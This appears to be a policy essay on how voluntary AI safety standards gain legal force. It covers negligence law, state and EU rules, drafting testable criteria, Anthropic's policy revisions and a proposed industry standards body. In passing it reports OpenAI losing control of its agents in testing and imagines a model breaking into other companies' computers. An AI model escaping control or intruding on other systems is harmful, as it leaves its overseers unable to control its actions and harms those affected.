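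The leading American case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather forecasts that would have sent them into shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that the courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

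The case also shows how a claimant can prove causation. Other tugs on the same route had received the forecasts and taken shelter, so the court could see what a radio would have changed. Someone suing an AI company over a skipped safety test would likewise have to show that the test would probably have revealed the fault and that the company would then have acted on it. If a competitor ran the test, its records could be valuable evidence.

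American courts now generally treat industry custom as evidence that either side can use but that doesn't settle the case. The American Law Institute, a private body that cannot bind anyone, takes this position in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow. Medicine is the main exception, because courts have traditionally let doctors' customary practice define their duty. Courts have generally not done the same for software developers.

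Judges often treat a published voluntary standard much as they treat custom, meaning what companies actually do, even though a standard may describe practices that hardly any company follows yet. Six signatures would not be enough to make the Accord's measures custom. Companies would first have to hire the auditors, form the committees and keep using them. Until then, a claimant could offer the Accord as useful evidence that the industry's leaders thought these precautions sensible and practicable, but not as proof of custom.

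Hand later put the test for negligence into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the resulting loss. L here is the harm to the victims, whereas in the earlier inequality about when compliance pays it was the loss to the company. A successful lawsuit narrows the gap between the two by making the company pay for harm to strangers.

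Suppose that a test costs $2 million and would cut the probability of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. It would reduce expected harm by $5 million, so skipping it would be negligent even if no other company runs it. If the test cost $8 million, skipping it would not be negligent by this measure, even if a panel recommended it. Courts seldom have good estimates of the probability of an accident, so a panel would help judges more if it published estimates of what its recommendations cost and how much they reduce risk, rather than the recommendations alone.

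A company's own rules are harder to use against it in a negligence claim than in a deception claim. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. The reasoning is that a company should not be worse off for setting itself a higher standard. Under this rule, an AI company with an unusually strict safety framework could break it without being negligent, though it might still have deceived anyone to whom it had advertised the framework. This defense is weaker against an outside standard, which the company cannot as easily describe as a goal it set for itself.

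### When the body that wrote the standard is sued

Advisory bodies can also be liable for bad advice. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the association that set standards for most American blood banks. William Snyder had contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in 1984, before there was a licensed test for the virus. Blood banks could instead have tested for signs of past hepatitis B infection, which was common among people at high risk of AIDS. The jury found the association negligent for not recommending this test.

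The association argued that it owed no duty to a patient it had never dealt with. With one justice dissenting, the court disagreed, largely because of the influence the association had sought and obtained. It inspected and accredited blood banks, its members had to follow its standards, and government regulators relied on its judgement. It could foresee that patients would suffer if it was careless.

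Other courts have been more reluctant to find a duty. In 1999 a California appeals court held, in a case about another 1984 transfusion, that the same association owed the patient no duty. California's courts matter more to most American AI companies, so *Snyder* shows that standard-setters could be held liable, but it is not a settled rule. The risk also depends on what a body does. A panel that publishes a report and disbands has little in common with the blood banks' association, but an institute that certifies AI companies, and whose certificates regulators rely on, would be much closer to it.

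The association lost because it had recommended too little, so fear of liability could lead later advisory bodies to recommend precautions while the science is still uncertain. But the same fear might lead unpaid experts to refuse to join, or to write only principles too general for anyone to blame for an accident. A body could sensibly protect itself by recording the evidence it considered and its reasons for rejecting a precaution, since negligence depends on whether a decision was reasonable when the body made it.

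### Statutes that refer to voluntary documents

A legislature can decide in advance what legal effect following a voluntary standard will have. Texas did this for the AI Risk Management Framework in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The framework was published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. In 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks and about two hundred suggested actions.

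Under the Texas law, a company has a defence against liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The defence also covers violations it discovers in other ways, such as through adversarial testing or user feedback. The law therefore rewards companies for looking for their own faults. Following NIST is not enough on its own, although people often describe the law as protecting any company that does.

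The defence also covers little of what worries people about frontier models. The Texas act's prohibitions on private companies depend largely on intent. For example, a company may not develop a system deliberately to encourage self-harm or crime. If a developer's model accidentally broke into another company's computers, the developer would probably not need the defence, because it would not have violated the act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and a company normally has sixty days to correct a violation.

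"Substantially complies" is also hard to define, because NIST wrote its suggestions for organisations to adapt to their own circumstances and did not say how many of the two hundred actions would be enough. A company and the attorney general could both read the profile carefully and disagree. Because the defence refers to the latest version, NIST can also change what qualifies for the defence without a vote in Texas. States that borrow a voluntary standard in this way depend on whoever controls its revision. In July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

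The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more closely connected to binding duties. Under the AI Act, developers of these models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act states these duties broadly, and the code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes measures for meeting them. For example, signatories with the most capable models must write a safety framework, send it to the Commission's AI Office, and generally bring in independent evaluators.

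A company that signs the code may rely on it to show that it complies with the act. One that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets them. Signing doesn't give immunity, and it carries less weight than following a formal European standard, which would create a legal presumption of compliance. But a company that signs knows what evidence the regulator expects. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

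Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The duties that the code covers began to apply in August 2025, and the act gave the Commission the power to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, far more than the FTC obtained from Google.

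### Do legal risks make companies promise less?

If a company can face legal action for breaking a promise, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Deception law strengthens this incentive because it punishes false statements but rarely punishes silence. Google faced a count over the advertising code only because it had claimed to follow the code. The puffery rule also favours vague wording, since a company that promises "robust" testing takes less legal risk than one that promises forty hours of testing by outsiders.

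Admitting failures can also create legal risk. California's complaint uses OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. According to Infobae, the FTC's inquiry includes METR, an independent research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse their safety incidents. The agency has not accused METR of anything, but a company's lawyers may now hesitate to invite outsiders to document what went wrong.

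It is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from the law, because nobody can observe the stricter promises companies would have made without the legal risk. The Accord and the Seoul commitments are both loosely worded in places, but companies may prefer loose wording because it is easier to satisfy.

Vague wording doesn't fully protect a company. When a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the misleading one. Negligence and unfairness cases don't depend on a promise, so a company that promised nothing can still lose to a claimant who cites standards its competitors accepted. In Europe, a developer that refuses to sign the EU's code of practice still has to comply with the AI Act.

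Assessors can also mark companies down for vague promises. If a standard requires a stated threshold, a named auditor or a date, an assessor can give a company no credit for a promise that contains none of these, and publish that score beside its competitors'. The vague promise may still be legally safer, but it no longer looks as good as a precise one. This works only if customers, investors or legislators pay attention to the scores, and a company that expects a lawsuit to hurt it more than a bad score would will still choose vague wording.

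## How should a recommendation be worded so that it can be tested?

An assessor can mark a company down for a vague promise only if the standard is more precise than the promise. A drafter can check the standard's wording by imagining two assessors, one friendly to the AI industry and one hostile to it, judging the same evidence. If they would reach different verdicts, the wording needs more work. Precision also has drawbacks, which depend on what the drafter makes precise.

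### What each drafting choice costs

A drafter can state a principle, such as that companies should test their models thoroughly, or a specific rule, such as that two outside teams should attack each model before release. Principles are easier to apply to unforeseen cases, but the assessor has to interpret them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite of the company's safety framework, relies mostly on principles. It recommends that developers of dangerous models make a "strong argument" that the risks are low, and it no longer ties each level of danger to a fixed set of safeguards. Anthropic also concedes there that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

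Specific rules are easier to apply, but they go out of date. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests alone don't show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies haven't settled the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. A rule based on the quick tests would now flag nearly every new Anthropic model without showing which ones were dangerous.

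A rule can contain a number and still be untestable. Version 3.0's threshold for models that automate AI research applies once Anthropic determines that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. AI progress has no agreed unit, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

Drafters also choose between process criteria, which concern what a company does, such as hiring an auditor, and outcome criteria, which concern what happens, such as whether a model breaks into someone else's computers. The public cares about outcomes, but serious accidents are too rare to show much about how careful a company is. A company with a 5% chance of a serious accident each year would still have about a 60% chance of going ten years without one. Process criteria produce evidence much sooner, but a company can meet all of them and still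 release a dangerous model.

Measured performance on a test is often a workable compromise. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for testing the filters that stop people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Its own staff and tools would become at least as good at getting around the filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find flaws in them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of former goals, gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026.

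The Accord's signatories promised to establish both "standards and best practices", which can be quite different. A minimum standard describes conduct that no company should fall below, and best practice describes what the most careful companies do. An assessor can fairly condemn a company for missing a minimum, but missing best practice may only show that the company is ordinary. Six competitors who must all agree on a minimum will probably set it near what the least careful of them already does, while best practice can be too expensive for small developers. A standard can include both if it labels each criterion as a minimum or best practice.

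A fixed date is easier to check than an open-ended aim, but a company may do the work badly to meet it, or promise only what it was about to do anyway. Dates are especially awkward for research because nobody knows how long it will take. Anthropic dealt with this in its goal on filters by stating that it had only "moderate confidence" of success, so readers knew in advance that a miss was possible.

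Drafters can easily overlook scope, meaning which models a criterion covers. A criterion that names particular models is clear, but it won't cover a successor with a different name or a model that the company never releases. A criterion for the whole company avoids these gaps but may require expensive tests of harmless products. Drafters can instead define the models by what they can do or how the company uses them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's regular reports on risk must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They cover other internal models only if Anthropic decides that those models could pose significant extra risk. An assessor can check whether a model is used for such research more easily than they can check Anthropic's judgement about extra risk.

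A criterion should also state who must supply the evidence. Otherwise, an assessor can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has met the criterion, and may give it the benefit of the doubt. If the criterion requires the company to supply evidence, disclosing nothing counts as failure. This requirement gives companies more work and may make them reveal sensitive details, and someone still has to check the evidence they supply. For example, Anthropic's goal on filters had a benchmark and a date, but the company planned to assess the result in its own report.

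### Turning the auditor promise into criteria

These wording choices matter for the Accord's promise of an outside audit. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the Accord's wording, under which "an independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do this work, but the criticism is still correct.

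Suppose an advisory body replaces the promise with four criteria, and a company hires a financially independent auditor on time but shows the auditor only documents and publishes nothing. The figures and dates in the table are invented, except for the 31 December deadline, which comes from the White House milestones.

| Criterion | Evidence required | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
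| The company provides no more than 5% of the auditor's annual income | A signed statement from the auditor, with supporting accounts | Provided 2% | Met |
| The auditor can test the models and their controls directly, as well as read documents | The auditor's own description of its access | Showed documents only | Not met |
| The auditor starts work by 31 December 2026 | A signed contract and a record of the first day's work | Auditor started on 15 December | Met |
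| The company publishes a summary of the audit's scope, findings and unresolved problems within 60 days of its end | The published summary | Published nothing | Not met |

The company meets the Accord's original wording because an independent outside auditor is assessing its controls. A critic could object that documents alone can't show whether the controls are working, but the Accord doesn't specify what the auditor must see, so the company could reply that its auditor was satisfied. Under the four criteria there is little to dispute, because anyone can see which two the company fails.

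The new wording could exclude small specialist evaluators and favour large firms that know less about AI models. With a 5% cap, an accounting firm with an annual income of $400 million could accept up to $20 million from one AI company, while a specialist evaluator with an income of $4 million could accept only $200,000, which might not pay for a thorough audit. A drafter could raise the cap for small evaluators that disclose all their clients, but this would weaken the guarantee of independence.

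The cap also misses some conflicts. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it later reviews. If the design work was cheap, or the company paid for it in an earlier year, the evaluator could satisfy the cap and still be judging its own work. Preventing this would take a separate criterion, such as a ban on evaluators reviewing controls they helped design in the previous three years.

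Testing models directly gives more people access to systems that thieves would like to steal, and a public summary that describes an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. The criteria could let the company withhold such details until it has fixed the fault, as long as the summary discloses the omission. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system, which is a good reason to require the summary to list what the auditor did not examine.

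### "Will aim to", "agreed to" and "committed to"

Some verbs in the White House milestones of December 2026 are more demanding than others. CNA reports that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027, but that the signatories "committed to" having minimum internal standards by then.

If a company promises only to "aim to hold" a committee meeting by 31 January and misses the date, it can say that the directors' diaries didn't allow one. To show that it broke its word, an assessor would need evidence that it never really tried, such as company records showing that no invitation or agenda was ever written, and those records are inside the company. If the promise were "will hold a meeting by 31 January", the assessor would need only the date of the meeting.

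"Committed to" is much firmer than the weak verb used for the committee's meeting, but it is easy to check whether a committee has met. The commitment to "minimum" standards is close to untestable, because CNA's account does not explain what they must contain or who decides. If each company defines its own, it could adopt a single page of general statements on 30 January and keep its commitment in full.

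An outside body could set the minimum instead, perhaps by listing the controls that every developer needs. The six companies could also include such a list in the shared standards they have promised. Even without a common list, publishing the six internal standards side by side would still let readers see which company's was the least demanding.

The companies also "agreed to" hire an external auditor by 31 December, but they could meet this commitment by signing a contract before the auditor had examined anything. The auditor's job also differs between the two documents. In the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls operate as intended, while in the December statement it will "monitor model safety". The December wording could describe a broader job, because a model can be unsafe even when every control works as its designers intended. The difference may also just be loose summarising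 by the White House. An assessor needs to know which text governs, but neither document specifies this.

### When a company rewrites its own promise

Criteria also have to change over time, or companies will eventually pass tests that no longer matter. But a company that can rewrite the standard whenever it likes can't be held to its earlier promises. Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is the best-known example of this problem in AI.

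Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until Version 3.0, describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

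Anthropic gave three reasons. It said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

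These reasons all involve competition. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It adds that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that by changing its policy, Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and so made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in future. Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before it had to act on the old promise, but objects in a follow-up post that Anthropic can alter the new policy at any time, and concludes that it is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

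This last objection goes a little too far. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds several commitments that don't depend on competitors. One is to keep at least the existing level of protection on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. An assessor can test that commitment for as long as it remains in the policy, though Mowshowitz is right that nothing in the policy guarantees how long that will be.

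Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers the old requirements a mistake that distorted Anthropic's safety work. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Some of the dispute therefore comes from poor drafting. A pledge this important should not depend on the word "implicitly". If Anthropic intended to pause only when its competitors did the same, it could have written that condition into the policy in 2023, and fewer people would have felt misled.

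Version 3.0 contains a conditional promise of this kind. Anthropic says it will try to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too, but Anthropic decides whether it is confident. The condition would be easier to test if it named those developers and described what evidence of their conduct would be enough.

A company may also act cautiously without a promise. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Its chief executive still opposes halting AI development itself, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, but he favours slowing down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause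 is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. It doesn't show that the old pledge was unnecessary, because a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

### Safeguards for revision

A public version history lets outsiders see what a company used to promise. Anthropic's is fairly good. It lists the dates of earlier versions, and its archive of goals records each goal's original wording, the date the company set it, the target date and the outcome. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't meet them, and readers can check this against the archive.

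Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and by 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). Not every revision weakened the policy. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help to choose the company's board, the power to approve outside reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). Other changes are harder to classify, such as the updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. An assessor who used February's thresholds to judge the company's conduct in August would be using the wrong test.

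Assessors should score a company's conduct against the commitment as it was worded at the time. Suppose a company promises to pause training if a model reaches a certain threshold. A model reaches it on 10 May, but the company continues training and deletes the promise on 1 June. An assessor who checked in July and read only the latest text would find no breach, even though the company broke its promise in May.

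This method doesn't catch a company that sees the threshold coming and deletes the promise on 1 May, but requiring ninety days' notice of changes would. The promise would then remain in force until 30 July, so it would still apply on 10 May. Customers, employees and legislators would also have time to object. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so outsiders couldn't respond to the final text beforehand.

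Notice periods can also delay improvements, so a sensible rule would let a company strengthen a promise immediately but make it wait before weakening one. Many revisions strengthen some promises and weaken others. Version 3.0, for example, removed the pledge to pause but added regular public reports on risk. If the rule applied to each promise separately, the reports could begin at once while the pledge stayed in force for another ninety days.

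Even with these safeguards, a company could keep every current promise by promising less each year. An assessor who publishes only a compliance rate would reward it for this. A fairer report would contain two findings, one on whether the company did what its policy required and another on whether the policy had weakened since the last assessment.

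## Who should run the body, pay for it and see the evidence?

A company that writes its own criteria, chooses its own assessor and pays for the assessment can make sure it passes. An outside body could do some of this work. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Because AI companies would found it, its independence would depend on details such as who appoints the board and who can cut the budget.

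### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information. Its article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web repeated the story but had not verified it.

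Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a fuller account of the same report for Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The Authority would have four tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- clarify how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

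Clarifying old promises could be especially useful because the 2023 and 2024 commitments included so few criteria. If the Authority defined adequate outside testing, for example, a journalist could check all three founders against the definition. But the founders would help decide what their own promises meant, and they could choose a meaning they already satisfy.

In September, the working group had still not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, though some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group had also not decided who could join or which models the standards would cover. Li reports that the group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. Stan adds that the companies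 had not set out any enforcement powers. The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

A purely private body was not the companies' first choice. In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to Li, the White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

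The three companies already have the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety standards. One person who had been involved with the Forum's work doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation. The Authority's plans for certifying auditors and possibly testing models are more ambitious than anything the founders announced for the Forum, so the criticism may be unfair, but that will be easier to judge once the Authority has published a standard that one of its founders fails.

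### What FINRA has that a voluntary body lacks

The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set rules for its members. It has more than 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people.

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but its powers resemble a government regulator's. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. FINRA writes rules for these firms, inspects them and investigates suspected breaches. If a hearing panel finds against a firm, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it, and an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. The firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court.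 The SEC can also approve, change or veto FINRA's rules, as Morgan (2026) explains in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Undecided, with no law requiring it |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
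| Government supervision | The SEC reviews rules and hears appeals | None planned |
| If a member leaves | It has to stop dealing with the public | It could keep selling its models |

In the earlier inequality about when a company benefits from complying, L is the loss the company suffers if an assessor finds a breach. FINRA can impose much of that loss itself, whereas the Authority would have to rely on customers, investors or legislators to react.

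The comparison with FINRA would have limits even if Congress gave an AI body the same powers. FINRA has thousands of members, so it could lose any one of them and still function, while an AI body might have six and could hardly function without the largest. FINRA also mostly checks conduct that regulators have understood for decades, such as brokers misleading customers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), points out that frontier AI assessment has no settled science. It recommends continuous monitoring and certifying a company's processes, because a certificate based on one test of one model soon goes out of date.

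### Should the government supervise it?

The usual argument for a private body is that it can pay more and move faster than a federal agency. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that agencies have to hire on civil service pay scales and often take years to write a rule. That is a reason to use private experts, but not to let them work unsupervised.

Supervision tends to grow. The Cato Institute describes how the SEC gradually took more control over the financial industry's self-regulatory organisations, until it was often deciding the rules and reviewing the results. Cato accepts that some of this was justified, because these organisations can punish firms and exclude them from the market. AI companies that ask for light supervision could therefore end up with what is effectively a federal regulator, which critics of private regulation would consider an improvement.

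Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. An AI body that reported to the SEC would then have a supervisor whom the president can dismiss, so a president could press the body to approve a friendly company's model or delay a critic's.

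Morgan argues that the FINRA model violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which sets out how people who exercise federal executive power must be appointed, because FINRA's officials enforce federal law without having been appointed that way. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in a brief in a case against the SEC, so this is one side's view. In 2024 a federal appeals court did stop FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but it let the rest of the proceedings continue. A purely voluntary Authority would probably avoid the problem because it would enforce no federal law, but giving it the powers that would make it effective would expose it to this objection.

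Graham Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Morgan. Steele accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but says they cannot replace public oversight. Financial history partly supports him. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through a separate advisory business largely outside their authority. Public oversight may be necessary, but it failed just as badly in this case, because the SEC had authority over the advisory business, received detailed warnings and still missed the fraud.

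### Who chooses the board, and how does it vote?

FINRA's rules require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which a board's public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest, so reserving seats for the public does not guarantee independence.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to oversee American auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed, shows how much depends on who makes the appointments. In early 2026, its new appointees included a former senior partner at one of the large audit firms it supervises and two people from the Trump administration, according to Jacobin's *Donald Trump Is Kneecapping Corporate Oversight* (2026). Jacobin is a socialist magazine and hostile to the administration. People who have worked in an industry know where to look for its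 faults, so a past job there shouldn't disqualify anyone for life. A waiting period and a ban on deciding cases about a former employer would deal with most of the conflict of interest.

Some of the people considered for the Authority could also have conflicts of interest. Li reports that the working group had considered former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, two former White House technology officials and the venture capitalist David Friedberg to lead it. Possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates. If Barnes and Christiano became advisers, the Authority would need to keep Barnes out of any decision about certifying METR and Christiano out of decisions about OpenAI.

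None of these candidates comes from a trade union or a consumer group. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026), another Roosevelt Institute article, calls for workers and civil society to be included, and Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments. These members might know less about testing models, but they have no reason to protect a developer's sales.

Gadinis thinks accounting solved the problem of appointments. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and the profession ran it for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their positions at firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a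 veto over appointments, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

This is the best precedent for a private standard-setter that governments trust, but the accountants reformed because they wanted an approval that the SEC could withhold. The three AI companies currently need no comparable approval. Formal independence also does not always protect a standard-setter from political pressure. In March 2009, members of Congress pressed the board that writes American accounting standards to relax its rules on valuing banks' troubled assets, and the board did so about three weeks later.

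Voting rules can undo a careful choice of members. Suppose a board has eight public members and five from AI companies. If a standard needs a simple majority, or seven votes, the public members can pass it alone. If it needs three-quarters, or ten votes, any four company members can block it. If it needs a unanimous vote, any one company member can block it, so the standard can be no stricter than the least careful company on the board will accept.

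Open membership can also be abused. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal to allow it failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers' conduct was not immune from antitrust law. An AI body could prevent this by giving each interest group a fixed share of the votes.

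A body should also publish its dissents. American accounting standards name the board members who voted against them and give their reasons, and Meta's Oversight Board includes minority views in its decisions. Suppose an AI panel votes seven to six for two weeks of outside testing, and the minority wanted six weeks. If the panel publishes only the result, readers will assume that its experts considered two weeks enough. But a company that fails the standard may quote the dissenters, and members may bargain less freely if they know their disagreements will be published. The panel could keep its discussions private and publish only the final votes and reasons.

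### Who pays?

Bodies funded by the companies they judge have a poor record in finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds and similar investments paid the agencies that rated those investments. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluators.

They propose that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, and that AI companies pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use. A company gains little by funding a tool that evaluators also use on its competitors, as long as it doesn't control how the tool works.

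Independent funding may be hard to find. Governments could provide it, but they could also withdraw it. Some of the largest donors to AI safety research have invested in AI companies, so a ban on industry money would have to cover donors who hold shares in those companies as well as the companies themselves. Another option is a compulsory levy. Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to fund the board that writes their accounting standards in this way, so no company can punish the board by refusing to pay.

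A voluntary body can't impose a levy, but it can ask companies to pay in advance, as Meta did when it put funds for its Oversight Board in a trust. Suppose three companies each give an AI body $20 million a year. A company that expects a bad report can threaten to withdraw a third of the budget. If each had instead paid $60 million at the start to cover three years, the threat would have little effect until the money began to run out. Nguyen and colleagues would also include access to models in the same multi-year agreement, because a company that has to keep paying could still deny the evaluators access.

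### Should one body write the standard and judge companies by it?

A body that both sets standards and inspects companies can correct its criteria when inspectors find them confusing or easy to evade. FINRA writes and enforces rules, and INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety institute, sets objectives for power plants and reviews the plants against them.

A body that judges companies by its own standard has a reason to overlook the standard's faults, and it may soften a criterion that an important member is about to fail. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore have separate organisations write the standards, provide the testing tools and carry out the evaluations. Gadinis also wants a written standard and a separate corps of auditors. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* proposes that Congress or a rulemaking process set the risk thresholds,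 accredited private testers assess models, and CAISI establish how to measure risk. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the experts who advised California's governor in November recommended that the state, not the companies, set the baseline.

The Authority would also split the jobs if it certified auditors and left testing to them. It would still have power over the results, because an auditor might worry about losing its certificate if it failed one of the founders. The Authority could reduce this risk by giving written reasons for withdrawing a certificate and letting auditors appeal to someone outside the industry.

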